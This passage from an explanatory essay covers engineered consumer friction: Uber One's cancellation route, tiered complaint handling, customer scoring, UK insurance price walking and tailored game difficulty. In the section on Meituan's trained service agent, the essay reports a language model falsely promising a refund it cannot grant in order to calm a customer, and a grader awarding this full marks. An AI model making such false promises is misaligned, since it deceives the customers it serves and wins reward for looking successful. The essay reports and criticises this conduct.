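The cancellation route changed when less than 48 hours remained before the billing date. For a significant part of the period that the FTC examined, the "End membership" button was missing for everyone in that window. A customer could reach the fourth screen and find no way to continue.

At other times the button was there, but it didn't let the customer cancel. After she answered the survey and refused the pause and the discount, she got a screen saying that she could save $25 each month by staying, with no button to end the membership. Small print warned that her next payment might already be in process and told her to contact support. Pressing "Close" often sent her back to the survey, and going through the screens again led to the same final screen. Some customers pressed "Close" and assumed that they had cancelled.

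Those who understood the message had to find support on their own, because Uber added directions only after it learned of the FTC's investigation. They had to go from "Account" to "Help" and through three more menus to reach a page about cancelling. The top of that page gave instructions for the in-app route that had just failed, and an empty box for typing a request was at the very bottom. The next screen didn't confirm that the request had succeeded. Customers who wanted to follow up had to go back to "Help" and find a chat that hadn't been listed there before. Many people reported waiting hours, or as long as a day, for an answer.

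This adds up to as many as 23 screens and 32 actions if the customer goes around the loop once and otherwise makes no mistakes. That is close to the worst case for someone who knows where to go. In a footnote, the FTC concedes that a customer who went straight to "Help" could have cancelled in 10 screens and 14 actions. The FTC considers this less likely because Uber instructed people to try the in-app route first.

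Customers who completed the cancellation process might still be charged. The FTC alleges that Uber billed people before the stated date, often 24 to 48 hours early, and charged them for another month after support had confirmed the cancellation. Missing the cancellation window on an annual plan could cost $96.

If people cancelled a monthly plan on a random day, only about one in 15 would do so in the last two days. But in 2022 Uber decided that anyone who cancelled a free trial would lose the benefits immediately, which gave people a reason to wait until the end and made them more likely to run into the 48-hour rule. According to internal documents that the FTC cites, the purpose of ending the benefits immediately was to "minimize the number of early quitters".

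The rule may therefore have sorted people by their habits without any model of them. People who tend to leave paperwork to the last minute would hit the longer route more often than people who cancel as soon as they sign up. The sorting would be crude, because a careful person who wanted to use the whole free trial would hit the longer route too.

### Uber's internal documents

In August 2023, an Uber employee worried that the screen told people to contact support even though support might be unable to cancel because the payment was already pending. In an internal document from that November, staff blamed the 48-hour policy for "customer frustration due to lack of transparency" and noted that confused users were contacting support.

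Uber had also tested how much its departing customers wanted to stay, and only 15% were willing to keep Uber One for $1. If we take the other 85% at their word, a month of membership was worth less than $1 to them, so cancelling at the full price would gain them at least $8.99 a month. We can use that figure as *b* in the earlier model. Someone who considers only the next month's fee will get through 7 screens if each costs her less than about $1.28, but 23 screens only if each costs less than about 39 cents. Someone whose effort cost per screen is between those amounts would cancel on an ordinary day but give up in the last two days before renewal. The real gap may be wider, because writing to support and waiting for an answer is more trouble than pressing a button.

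### Uber's reply and the state of the case

Uber denies charging people without their consent and says customers can cancel in the app at any time. According to Engadget's *FTC sues Uber over claims the company makes subscriptions hard to cancel*, Uber acknowledges that people within 48 hours of a charge once had to go through support, but says they no longer do. Uber has also said that it explained the 48-hour rule at sign-up and ended it in December 2024, and that most people now cancel in 20 seconds or less. In a later statement quoted in Jacobs's *Uber sued by FTC and states over deceptive billing and cancellation practices*, the company called its sign-up and cancellation steps clear and lawful and warned that the suit could disrupt most subscription services.

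The FTC agrees that the rule appeared at sign-up, but says it was only in small gray print at the bottom of the checkout page. The 20-second figure applies to the cancellation process after the rule ended, so it doesn't show how long people needed before.

A cutoff before billing can have an innocent purpose, since a payment already being processed may be hard to stop. That would explain why Uber couldn't cancel the coming charge, but not why the app couldn't record that the customer wanted no charges after it.

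By late April 2026, a federal judge in California had refused to dismiss most of the case, including the claims about cancellation. *FTC v. Uber* (Berge, 2026) reports that the judge dismissed a claim about the phrase "$0 delivery fee" and told the states to set out their claims separately, which they did in the May filing. At that stage a judge decides only whether the alleged conduct, if it happened, could break the law. In June the two sides were still exchanging evidence, and *Judge Pans Uber's 'Nonstop' Discovery Violation In FTC Fight* (Atkins, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge found Uber in "nonstop violation" of an April deadline for handing over data. No court had yet decided whether the FTC's account was true.

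### From a date to a person

If the FTC's account is right, Uber One is a documented case of state-triggered friction, and the rule behind it would have been something like this:

*If the next charge is less than 48 hours away, show the long route.*

The following step is an inference, and the FTC alleges nothing of the kind. The same structure would work with a different condition:

*If this customer's predicted chance of giving up is above 60%, show the long route.*

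The screens and the code that chooses between them could stay as they are. The company would have to add a model that scores each customer, and could train it on records of who had abandoned a cancellation and where. This would be more work than checking a date, but the exit survey suggests that Uber's app could already use information about an individual customer to choose later screens.

Customers could discover the 48-hour rule, and several quoted in the complaint describe it accurately. If the long route depended on a score instead, the rule would be harder to discover. Dan might complain about 23 screens and hear from Ruth, who had the same plan and billing date, that she needed only seven.

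In October 2026, the FTC pressed Uber, Delta, Target and several other companies to explain how they use personal data to set individual prices and workers' pay, according to Law360's *FTC Probes Delta, Uber, Others Over Data-Driven Pricing*. A company could answer fully without revealing how it decides which cancellation screen each customer sees.

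## Customer scores that decide who waits and who gets a refund

To get a refund, a customer needs someone at the company to agree, whereas she can usually cancel a subscription by reaching the right button. The company can therefore make refunds harder to get without designing any screens, by limiting what the first person who answers the phone can offer.

### The agent who can't say yes

In *Why Customer Service Frustrates Consumers*, Dukes and Zhu (2019) built an economic model of this arrangement. First-level agents can offer only limited compensation. A dissatisfied customer who wants more has to take her claim to a manager, which is slow and annoying, so she does it only if the extra money is worth the hassle to her. The main result is that a firm can earn more with two levels than with one, because people with minor complaints settle for the first offer and some people with false complaints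 give up.

In an invented example, a hundred people complain about a faulty $60 kettle. Getting through to a manager feels to each of them like losing some amount between $0 and $60, with every amount equally common. Each call to a manager costs the firm $8.

| First agent may offer | People who press on | Paid to customers | Managers' time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | 0 | $6,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
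| $30 | 50 | $4,500 | $400 | $4,900 |
| Nothing | 100 | $6,000 | $800 | $6,800 |

With a $30 limit, only people whose hassle cost is below $30 go on to the manager. Ruth, whose hassle cost is $10, goes on and gets the full $60, while Dan, whose hassle cost is $45, takes the $30. The firm saves $1,100 without measuring anything about either of them. Offering nothing backfires, because then everyone has $60 to gain by going to the manager.

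If hassle costs ran only up to $20, everyone would press on for the extra $30, and the second level would lose the firm money. *Exploiting Hassle Costs by Tiered Customer Complaint Management* (Dukes, 2016) presents an earlier version of the model, in which the structure is also profitable only if customers' hassle costs are high enough. That version assumes that the firm honors legitimate complaints, and it predicts that first-level agents will have more authority when the product is expensive. The kettle example suggests why. If the kettle cost $120 and the limit stayed at $30, people would have $90 to gain from the manager, and all of them would press on.

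The firm also has to count lost business. In the example, the second level saves $11 per complaint, so it stops being profitable once it cuts later profit from the average complainer by $11. Zhu told the University of Minnesota that companies that need customers to stay for years use fewer levels but probably charge higher prices to compensate. Companies with few competitors have less reason to worry about angry customers, according to the researchers' summary, *Why is customer service so bad?* (2019).

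That summary draws on interviews with call-center managers. One Indian call center, which served a seller of language courses, didn't let its first-level agents give refunds. Callers who insisted had to phone the American headquarters during business hours. But the Star Tribune's *'Your call is important to us'* (2020) reports that the pair relied on anecdotes and published reports and didn't measure customer service across industries. Their work therefore shows that the structure can be profitable, but not how many companies chose it for that reason.

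Like cancellation screens, the structure sorts people by how much they stand to gain relative to how burdensome they find the effort. Dukes and Zhu suggest that women, African Americans and Latinos may find the hassle more burdensome than others do. If so, applying the same rule to everyone would pay them less on average. A company that knew its customers rarely pressed their claims could also tailor the obstacle to them as a group by restricting its first-level agents further.

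### Listening for anger

In an article for The Conversation, Dukes and Zhu describe automated systems that replace the first-level agent and monitor the tone and pace of the caller's voice. If the caller sounds angry enough to stop being a customer, the system transfers the call to an experienced operator. Zhu told the Star Tribune that he knew of such cases: "They will only transfer you when you are about to explode." Neither article names a company that does this.

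Customer-scoring software can treat two people with the same complaint differently before either asks for a manager. It predicts whether a caller will stop being a customer, which overlaps with how much hassle they will tolerate but isn't the same. A furious caller may hang up after five minutes but remain a customer for years.

### What a customer is worth

Most documented customer scores measure something other than tolerance for hassle, such as how much profit a customer will bring or how likely she is to cheat. Suppose Dan spends a lot, rarely returns anything, and gives up easily, while Ruth spends little, returns half of what she buys, and persists. A company using a value score would answer Dan's call first, and one using a fraud score would probably pay his refund first. A company scoring hassle tolerance would put Ruth first in both cases, because a delay is more likely to make Dan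 give up.

In the Wall Street Journal investigation *On Hold for 45 Minutes?*, Safdar (2018) found that companies in several industries scored people by "customer lifetime value", an estimate of each person's long-term worth to the business. Some scores used only past purchases, while others used hundreds of inputs, including age, ZIP code and the number of returns. Customers couldn't see their scores, and no government agency monitored them.

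The marketing company Zeta Global, whose clients included wireless carriers, also scored how likely a customer was to switch carriers soon, based on signs such as repeated calls to the call center or a visit to a competitor's website. When this second score passed a threshold, the system alerted an agent. The higher the customer's lifetime value, the more likely Zeta was to recommend a quick response and perks such as a free phone.

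There is less evidence on hold times. When a valuable customer might leave, some carriers sent the call to a top-rated call center. Sprint said it routed calls mainly by the reason for the call and that lifetime value was one of many other factors. The head of Kustomer, which makes customer-service software, said some of its online retail clients used such scores to prioritize emails. Most of the companies Safdar asked wouldn't explain how they scored people, and the article has no figures for how much longer low scorers waited.

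Complaining could count against a customer. Some banks considered how often people called an agent or visited a branch. Opera Solutions, which worked with airlines, tracked each passenger's complaints over the previous 90 days. One of its executives argued that a high-value passenger who had suffered a real disruption and never complained should be compensated sooner than someone who kept complaining. If Dan flies often, staying silent would help him under this policy, but under the anger-detecting policy it would leave him talking to a machine.

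Using a value score to set wait times can still sort callers by how much waiting they will tolerate, because less patient callers are more likely to hang up. A value score is different from a prediction of inertia, which some insurers have used to set renewal prices.

*Learning and Acting Upon Customer Information* (2016) comes closer to measuring tolerance by examining how a firm could use what it learns about customers' reactions to decide which calls to send to cheaper offshore centers. Parloa (2026), which sells AI phone agents, has advised companies to use data from each call, including the caller's emotional tone and experience in the queue, in their rules for routing calls, making offers to keep customers and escalating complaints. This advice doesn't show what Parloa's clients do. But a company that logs queues by customer could see how long each person waits before hanging up, which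 is nearly a direct measurement of effort cost.

### Return rules for suspected cheats

In 2018, Best Buy was sending details of its customers' returns to The Retail Equation, a company that calculated a risk score for each person. MPR News' *Best Buy's return policy* (2018) reports that the store did this even when customers had a valid receipt. Returning used items, many items in a short time, or products that thieves favor could raise the score. If it was too high, a salesperson told the customer that the store would refuse her future returns, according to Information Today. She could ask for a report on herself, but it didn't include her score or the number of returns that would trigger a ban.

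The company said its system was meant to identify the 1% of shoppers whose behavior mimics fraud or abuse (Naked Capitalism, 2018). Honest shoppers can also behave this way. The plaintiffs in the class action *Hayden et al v. The Retail Equation, Inc. et al* (2020) accused The Retail Equation and 13 retailers of using customers' data for these scores without consent. A federal judge dismissed the claims against The Retail Equation and called the complaint "too vague" about the data involved, according to CDIA, a trade association for companies that handle consumer data.

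Newer tools can make a refund harder to get without refusing it outright. Pinch AI, a startup that detects return scams, offers what its chief executive calls "graduated friction" in AdExchanger's *New Startup Pinch AI Tackles The Growing Problem Of Ecommerce Return Scams*. A retailer can shorten a shopper's return window or make her bring the item to a shop, depending on how sure it is that she is cheating and how much loss it will accept. At the online retailer Rue Gilt Groupe, service agents will see a risk score from the fraud-detection company Riskified when someone asks for a refund or reports a missing package. The Paypers' *Rue Gilt Groupe adopts Riskified identity intelligence* describes the aim as faster service for trusted members and "targeted friction" for risky requests.

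These companies have a serious case for scoring customers. Retailers lose more than $100 billion a year to fraudulent returns, according to an industry estimate in Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg, brands are battling a surge*, and customers have begun to send AI-generated photos of damage that never happened. A few people can account for much of the loss. Riskified found 600 people who together cost the security-camera company Ring more than $4 million a year. If retailers don't single them out, they may have to set stricter rules for everyone. About 75% of the retailers that use the returns processor Happy Returns now charge for returns, according to WHIO-TV's *Returning holiday gifts prompts company to create AI fraud detection technology*.

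Happy Returns also scores each return for fraud. One warning sign is a customer starting a return so soon after delivery that she barely had time to open the package. CBS News' *Retailers fight return fraud with artificial intelligence* reports that the company flags about 1% of the returns at its drop-off locations for an extra check and confirms fraud in roughly 13.5% of those, so most flagged returns aren't proven fraudulent. The company also estimates that as many as one return in nine is fraudulent. If both figures measured the same thing, flagged returns would be only slightly more likely than average to be fraudulent, so the estimate probably includes abuse that an inspection can't prove.

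An honest customer loses little if the check is a quick look at a sweater in a warehouse, but can lose more if it requires a trip to a shop. Dan might abandon a $40 refund to avoid the drive, and the retailer would keep the money even though its score was meant only to predict fraud.

Asking a customer to bring in a broken laptop screens out false claims better than a long hold does, because anyone can wait on the phone. When a customer sent the bedding company Boll & Branch suspicious photos of torn sheets, its staff asked to see the damage on a video call and never heard back. One photo had an AI watermark, so fraud was the likely explanation. Without the watermark, the silence could also have come from an honest person who hated video calls. If a company trained its fraud model on abandoned claims as if they were proven fraud, the model would gradually start flagging honest customers who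 avoid such checks.

Companies can also gain by reducing friction. Market Business News' *Letting shoppers keep an item for a partial refund lifted later spending* describes a randomized experiment with 853,521 customers of an online marketplace. For some of them, AI systems assessed their messages and photos and could offer a partial refund without a return. Those customers later bought more, and after refund and processing costs the marketplace gained $4.41 in transaction value per customer over 90 days. They also made more return requests later, some apparently opportunistic. One of the researchers was affiliated with the marketplace.

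### An AI agent with a voucher budget

In *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Meituan, a Chinese company known for food delivery, trained a language model to handle complaints about cold or missing meals. In Dukes and Zhu's terms, it is a first-level agent. It can't give refunds, and the researchers wanted it to offer a voucher, its only form of compensation, in fewer than 30% of conversations.

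The model was trained on simulated customers, played by another language model, who differed in patience and tolerance for frustration. It received their messages but no information about these traits. It earned points for the customer's final satisfaction and the quality of each reply, and lost points for issuing a voucher. Whenever vouchers went over the limit, the training program raised the penalty for issuing them.

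In the harder of two tests, the larger trained model gave vouchers in 27.5% of conversations and averaged 3.05 out of 5 for satisfaction. A version that had only learned to imitate past conversations gave vouchers in 45% and averaged 2.15. The simulated customers were more satisfied on average with the model that gave fewer vouchers, though real customers might react differently. The averages don't show whether the model withheld vouchers more often from people who gave up easily.

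The grading rules took points off for giving in to anger or threats without evidence, which discouraged rewarding the loudest customers. But one published conversation shows another way to save money. A customer refused to send photos and kept demanding a refund. The smaller trained model had no power to grant one, but it promised to start the refund process immediately, and the customer told it to be quick and stopped arguing. Gao and colleagues praise the exchange, and it received full marks for logic, even though the grading rules forbid promising refunds.

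### Predicting who will appeal

The closest documented attempt to predict who will fight a refusal comes from health insurance. In an October 2024 report, the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations examined Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older Americans in place of the government's own plan. Patients often need the insurer's approval to move from a hospital to a nursing or rehabilitation facility. UnitedHealthcare refused 8.7% of these requests in 2019 and 22.7% in 2022. Across Medicare Advantage, patients or their doctors appeal only a small share of refusals, but insurers reverse the vast majority of the refusals that are appealed.

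In December 2022, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to "identify cases which may result in an appeal" and act on them earlier. At a follow-up meeting the next month, they asked whether they could compare past appeals with approval requests and flag similar cases. The stated goal was "making the correct decision early in the process", and the plan included collecting better medical information at the start. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations suspected that the effort might focus on refusals likely to be appealed rather than on wrong refusals in general. The emails show employees discussing the idea, but they don't show a finished system. In a follow-up letter, the subcommittee (2026) noted that UnitedHealthcare and other large insurers say they are reducing the burden of these approvals.

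A model that predicts which patients will appeal would measure their tolerance for hassle only in part, because appeals also depend on the strength of the medical case. It could still harm patients even if the insurer made appealing no harder. Suppose an insurer was going to wrongly refuse care to 100 patients, only 10 of whom would appeal. If it identified those 10 in advance and approved their care, none of its refusals would be overturned on appeal, and the other 90 would still go without care they were entitled to.

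## Insurance renewal prices set by how likely a customer is to shop around

UnitedHealthcare's employees discussed predicting which patients would fight a refusal. British home and motor insurers did predict which customers would stay if their price went up, and charged those customers more. In this practice, usually called price walking, an insurer attracts a customer with a low first price, sometimes below cost, and then raises it at each yearly renewal even if the risk stays the same.

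Most of the evidence comes from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's financial regulator, which can require companies to hand over their data. The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2019) draws on records from 24 insurers and intermediaries that set prices, covering more than 2 million home policies and nearly 4 million motor policies between 2014 and 2018. The FCA also surveyed more than 10,000 customers of 18 insurers and matched some of their answers to what they had paid. For each policy, it calculated a "customer margin", the share of the premium left after the expected cost of claims. This let it compare customers whose risks differed.

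### From a prediction to a price

An insurer estimates what a customer's claims will cost, adds its own expenses, and then decides what margin to charge on top. Only one firm in the FCA's sample used the same margin for all its business. Most firms used retention models, which estimate how likely customers are to renew at different prices.

Insurers can't see whether a customer will shop around, so they look for signs that tend to go with it. Some of the signs they used, such as the customer's age, also related to risk. Others included browser type, time of day, where the customer shopped and their history of credit searches. Firms' pricing models used from under 50 to over 400 such factors. The FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Market Study Final Report* (2020, technical annex) gives the example of a customer referred by their mortgage lender, who may care less about price. Insurers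 also kept testing small price changes to see how many customers they lost, so they set prices through the same loop of inferring, choosing and measuring that is used to tailor obstacles.

Write *k* for what a policy costs the insurer and *r*(*p*) for the chance that a customer renews at price *p*. The expected profit from a renewal offer is

*r*(*p*) · (*p* − *k*)

An insurer that raises a customer's renewal price by a pound earns a pound more if the customer stays, but loses its whole margin if the rise drives them away. The insurer therefore profits from raising the price as long as the chance of renewal barely falls.

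Suppose that Ruth and Dan own identical houses with the same risk, that each policy costs the insurer £150, and that both paid £165 in their first year. Ruth checks other offers every year and Dan doesn't. With invented renewal chances, the insurer's choice looks like this:

| Renewal price | Ruth's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Ruth | Dan's chance of renewing | Expected profit from Dan |
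|---|---|---|---|---|
| £165 | 92% | £13.80 | 97% | £14.55 |
| £180 | 80% | £24.00 | 96% | £28.80 |
| £210 | 35% | £21.00 | 94% | £56.40 |
| £250 | 10% | £10.00 | 90% | £90.00 |
| £290 | 3% | £4.20 | 80% | £112.00 |
| £330 | 1% | £1.80 | 55% | £99.00 |

The insurer profits most by charging Ruth £180 and Dan £290. Raising the price from £180 to £210 would lose it 45 of every 100 customers like Ruth, but only two of every 100 like Dan.

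The insurer probably wouldn't raise the price straight to £290. Since 2017, renewal notices have had to show last year's price, and a sudden jump could send Dan to a comparison website. The FCA notes that insurers may raise prices gradually for this reason. If the price goes up by £25 a year, it reaches £290 at Dan's fifth renewal. By then he has paid £375 more than he would have at £165 a year.

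### What happens if the customer does nothing

In the FCA's data, 59% of home policies and 68% of motor policies renewed automatically. Customers who didn't want this usually had to opt out, in most cases by phone, even if they had bought the policy online. Some renewal notices prominently stated that customers needn't do anything if their details hadn't changed. Automatic renewal protects people who forget to renew, who could otherwise lose their home cover or end up driving illegally. But a few firms also used it to help predict how much a customer would be willing to pay, and at least one charged higher margins to people who had it.

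The higher price was more profitable partly because Dan had to phone to stop the renewal. Suppose he could stop it online, and this cut his chance of renewing from 80% to 60% at £290 and from 90% to 85% at £250. The insurer would then expect to make £84 at the higher price and £85 at the lower one, so it would charge him £40 less. The FCA found that home insurance customers on automatic renewal left less often and paid higher margins than those without it, but it found neither pattern in motor insurance. Part of the difference in home insurance may arise because less active customers tend to leave automatic renewal on.

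Some insurers were also willing to negotiate with customers who called, but none of the renewal documents the FCA reviewed mentioned this. Of the survey respondents who tried to negotiate, 60% said they got the same cover for less. This is similar to Dukes and Zhu's complaint desk, where only people who persist get the full amount.

If neither Ruth nor Dan opens the renewal letter, Ruth pays £180 and Dan pays £290. The insurer has tailored the default price to each of them, but the steps for leaving are the same for both. Nothing in the FCA's findings suggests that insurers made the phone call harder for people they expected to stay, so the call was sludge that applied equally to everyone. Insurers predicted inertia on a large scale and took advantage of it mainly by charging more rather than by adding steps.

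The evidence also leaves some doubt about how individual the predictions were. Customers with similar risk who had been with the same insurer for the same number of years paid very different margins, as we would expect if the insurer assessed each customer separately. But some of that spread could have come from changes in competition over the year.

### How much people overpaid

The FCA's *General insurance pricing practices* (2020), the study's final report, compares what new and long-standing customers paid for the same typical risk. The last column, from the FCA's annex, compares renewing for ten years with paying the new-customer price every year.

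| Policy | New customer | Customer for more than five years | Extra cost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buildings | £130 | £238 | £817 |
| Buildings and contents | £165 | £287 | £1,043 |
| Contents | £56 | £138 | £666 |
| Motor | £285 | £370 | £782 |

The FCA counted 6 million policyholders who paid high prices in 2018, meaning at least 50% more than the market average for their risk. They would have saved £1.2 billion by paying the average, or about £200 each. About 10 million policies belonged to people who had stayed with their insurer for five years or more, but among those paying high prices, roughly a quarter of home customers and nearly half of motor customers had been with theirs for less than four years.

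The £1.2 billion covers a single year, and some of these people had received discounts earlier. Insurers also didn't keep all of it as profit, because they spent heavily on attracting new customers, partly through those discounts. The FCA found no evidence of excessive profits overall, but the five home insurers with the largest share of customers on high margins also had the highest operating profit margins in the sample.

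### Who paid more

Older people paid more mainly because they had stayed with their insurer longer. Once the FCA allowed for that, it found no consistent evidence that they paid higher margins than younger people. For combined buildings and contents insurance, people with incomes below £30,000 paid higher margins than those with higher incomes. The FCA found some evidence that vulnerable customers paid more for home insurance, but not for motor insurance.

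Insurers also earned higher margins on customers who seemed unaware of how pricing worked. The FCA classed customers as unaware if at least two of their survey answers suggested that they didn't understand it. Margins on these customers were 6 percentage points higher than on other customers in home insurance, but only 1 point higher in motor insurance.

The evidence linking hassle to higher margins is mixed. The FCA asked people how much they would have to save before they would search or switch, or how much they would pay to avoid each. The two together averaged £38 for home insurance and £42 for motor insurance. People with high switching costs didn't pay higher margins, though such costs are hard to estimate and insurers didn't track them directly. But home customers who said they could get a better deal and that it wasn't worth the hassle paid a median margin 14 points higher than those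 who thought their price was among the lowest on the market.

Long-standing customers with combined home insurance typically paid £122 more than new ones, about three times the average cost of searching and switching. So hassle alone probably doesn't explain why so many of them stayed. Someone who doesn't know about the saving thinks *b*, the benefit of switching, is zero, and won't try to switch however easy it is. A retention model can identify these people along with those who hate paperwork.

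Insurers seem to have learned which customers would stay mostly from their renewals. If insurers had known from the start, competition should have led them to offer these customers bigger first-year discounts. The FCA tested this by following people who bought new policies in 2014. In motor insurance, the median first-year margin was 11% for customers who renewed four times and 16% for those who never renewed, so the loyal customers did get a slightly better first-year deal. In contents insurance, their deal was slightly worse, with a margin of 51% against 49%. Rival insurers often knew too little to identify loyal customers and offer them a better deal, and these customers weren't looking for one.

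### The rule since 2022

Since January 1, 2022, an insurer has had to offer renewing home and motor customers a price no higher than it would charge them as new customers. The rule, in *ICOBS 6B.2 Setting renewal prices* of the FCA's insurance rulebook, applies when the firm prepares the renewal notice. Firms must also let people stop automatic renewal through at least the same channels they could use to buy the policy.

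The price rule limits what insurers can charge but doesn't ban them from predicting how a customer will respond to price. The FCA explains that insurers can still consider a customer's expected price sensitivity, provided that they calculate new-customer and renewal prices on the same basis. When setting the new-customer price, they must not systematically discriminate by how long someone has been with them, according to the FCA's *General Insurance Pricing Practices Q&As on the published rules*.

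A rule that only required Ruth and Dan to get the same renewal price would have backfired. The insurer's most profitable single price for both is £290, which would drive away almost everyone like Ruth without helping Dan. The link to new customers' prices matters because many new customers compare offers, so an insurer that quotes them £290 when rivals charge £165 will attract hardly anyone.

### What happened to prices

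The FCA expected some new customers to pay more under the rule, because their discounts had depended on overcharging others. FCA economists Chan, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) assessed their own regulator's work in *An evaluation of our General Insurance Pricing Practices (GIPP) remedies*. They collected data on roughly a tenth of the customers of 16 home insurers and 13 motor insurers to examine what happened after the rule took effect.

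| Average price, not adjusted for inflation | 2019–2021 | 2022–early 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home, new customers | £176.64 | £222.36 | +£45.72 |
| Home, existing customers | £272.02 | £271.53 | −£0.49 |
| Motor, new customers | £458.24 | £569.38 | +£111.14 |
| Motor, existing customers | £437.48 | £460.19 | +£22.71 |

The gap in home insurance roughly halved, almost entirely because new customers paid more. Existing customers' average price hardly changed, which was a cut in real terms because inflation was high. In motor insurance the gap widened, from about £21 to £109. Chan and colleagues count this as a success because new motor customers tend to be riskier and so should pay more. Their data support that reading, since margins rose less steeply with how long a customer had stayed than before the rule. But the comparison is rough, because the earlier period includes the pandemic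 and some firms had changed how they estimated claims.

These figures also mix the effect of the rule with rising costs, such as car parts and repairs. The rule applied to all insurers at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison. Chan and colleagues therefore compared policies whose margins had climbed steeply with each renewal with policies whose margins had not. They estimate that the rule cut the average motor insurance price by £6.63, with a range from 68p to £12.59. That would save customers about £1.6 billion over ten years, compared with the £2.5 billion the regulator had forecast. They found no statistically significant effect on home insurance prices. Their method can't detect a change that affected all insurers equally, and a small change in the average can hide large gains for some customers and large losses for others.

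Chan and colleagues couldn't tell who gained, because the data covered policies rather than people's circumstances. Those who gained might be vulnerable people who had struggled to shop around, or wealthy people who hadn't bothered. Those who lost might be skilled bargain hunters, or people on tight budgets who had relied on new-customer discounts.

The share of home policies that started with automatic renewal rose from 54% to 70%, and the share of motor policies rose from 74% to 77%. More customers also turned it off, especially in motor insurance, where the share who did so rose from 11% to 15%.

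Chan and colleagues conclude that price walking has fallen significantly, and report that most of the breaches the regulator found came from technical errors. They also describe two ways insurers might get around the rule. An insurer could launch a cheap brand, raise the price for all its customers once it had enough of them, and then repeat this with another brand. Or it could sell newcomers a basic "Bronze" policy and rename the existing one "Silver", without cutting its price. Dan would still pay more for staying where he was. The number of basic car policies on the comparison site Go.Compare almost tripled after the rule began, but household costs were rising at the same time, so people may just have wanted cheaper insurance.

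## Mobile games that tune difficulty to each player

British insurers tailored prices to each customer but not the effort required to leave. Mobile games tend to charge every player the same price for an extra life, but the software can change how badly each player needs one. According to Mobile Dev Memo's *Getting ML-Based App Personalization Right*, game companies mostly avoid personalized prices because players react badly to paying different amounts for the same item. Personalized difficulty is harder to object to because a player who keeps losing can't easily tell whether the game got harder or she was just unlucky.

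### Selling a way past the obstacle

Lundy, Raman and colleagues (2023) note in *Pay to (Not) Play* that over 90% of mobile games are free to download. Many make money by putting obstacles in front of players and selling ways around them. In the strategy game Clash of Clans, reaching one of the high ranks without paying takes two years and two days of waiting for timers. Only about 3.5% of mobile players spend anything, and most of the revenue comes from a few big spenders, whom the industry calls whales.

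*Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games* (Ascarza, Netzer and Runge, 2025) studies a puzzle game similar to Candy Crush Saga, in which players match pieces of the same color to complete each level.

| Obstacle | Free way past it | Paid way past it |
|---|---|---|
| Running out of lives after failed attempts | Wait 30 minutes for each new life | Buy a life |
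| A "gate" every 20 levels, starting at level 40 | Wait five days | Pay the equivalent of $1 |
| A hard level | Keep trying, sometimes 20 times or more | Buy an "extra" that makes the board easier |

Unlike someone in the simple model of giving up, a player can pay a price, *P*, to get past the obstacle. She will do so if *P* is less than both the benefit *b* and the total effort *n* · *c*. Suppose a level takes 20 tries, passing it is worth $3 to both Ruth and Dan, and $1 buys a sure way through. Each try annoys Dan as much as losing 10 cents, so he pays $1 to avoid $2 of annoyance. Ruth hardly minds trying again, so she keeps going. Someone as easily annoyed as Dan who values passing at only 50 cents will delete the game. Making a level harder therefore pushes some players to pay and others to leave.

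Across the game's first 100 levels, players were more likely to spend money during a round on harder levels (r = 0.55), but a larger share of the players who reached those levels never got past them (r = 0.88). These correlations can't show whether making the game harder would raise or lower total revenue.

### Easier boards, more revenue

The company ran the experiment on about 330,000 players who had passed level 20 but played fewer than 20 rounds in the previous week, which it took as a sign that they might quit. It randomly assigned 41.8% of them to a system that made their boards easier and left the rest at the normal difficulty. In the easier version, the goals of each level stayed the same, but pieces of the same color landed next to each other more often, and there were more special pieces that clear several others at once.

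People who had played less got more help. The mildest setting raised the chance of neighboring pieces matching by 20% and the chance of special pieces by 10%. For people who had played five rounds or fewer, the increases were 100% and 45%. The system recalculated the setting every midnight, so someone who reached 20 rounds in a week went back to normal difficulty.

| On the first day, unless stated | Normal boards | Easier boards |
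|---|---|---|
| Rounds won | 36.8% | 50.9% |
| Rounds played per person | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| New levels passed per person | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| People who played again the next day | 29.5% | 32.2% |
| Chance of using an extra in a given round | 2.29% | 2.04% |
| Rounds with a real-money purchase, per 1,000 people | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| Chance of paying real money to pass a gate, per round played while stopped there | 0.105% | 0.124% |

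Over 30 days, people in the easier group played on about one more day, played ten more rounds, and spent more money than the others. Ascarza and colleagues put the extra revenue at $0.07 per player in one place and $0.08 in another. About four fifths of it came from purchases and the rest from advertising. The estimate is rough because the company disguised its revenue figures and didn't share its advertising income. But easier play clearly raised revenue, although the company had expected people to spend more when the game was harder.

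Easier boards made people less likely to use an extra in any one round, but players went through enough additional rounds to use more extras overall. They were also more willing to pay at the gates, since a player who has just passed several levels wants to see the next one, and the five-day wait hadn't changed. So the company gained by making the boards easier while still charging at the gates. The experiment doesn't show that the game would earn more without any obstacles.

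Still, it is good evidence that profit doesn't always favor more friction. A company that wants to keep people has a reason to make a hard level easier, because the level blocks the progress that keeps them playing. The same company has a reason to add screens to the cancellation process, because they make it harder to leave.

### What tailoring added

Some or all of the 7 or 8 cents might have come from making the game easier rather than from tailoring it to each player. The comparison group played at normal difficulty, and there was no group in which everyone got easier boards regardless of how much they had played. Ascarza and colleagues expect that too easy a game would put off people who like a challenge, which would be a reason to tailor, but they couldn't test this because everyone in the experiment had been playing little. They suggest that future experiments start by randomly assigning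 different overall difficulty levels.

The tailoring was also fairly crude. Two people who had played the same number of rounds that week got the same odds, whatever their skill, patience or spending. The tailoring was therefore state-triggered rather than individually learned, despite the word "personalized" in the paper's title.

A study of pricing suggests that tailoring may sometimes add little. In *Price Discrimination and Big Data*, Pape, Helmers and colleagues used experimental data from a mobile puzzle game to simulate different ways of charging for content. The best single price would have raised the developer's profit by 340%, and charging each player the most he or she would pay would have raised it by 347%. Difficulty may work differently, because the same board can be dull for one player and impossible for another.

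The puzzle game might have earned more with finer targeting. Players who had bought something before level 20 brought in more than twice the average extra revenue when their boards got easier. Players who had been stuck on a level for a long time responded mainly by playing more, and their overall spending rose no more than average. A company trying to maximize revenue would therefore help its past customers first and might leave a frustrated player who never pays stuck. Her level would then be a tailored obstacle, even though nobody's game had become harder.

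### Choosing the opponent

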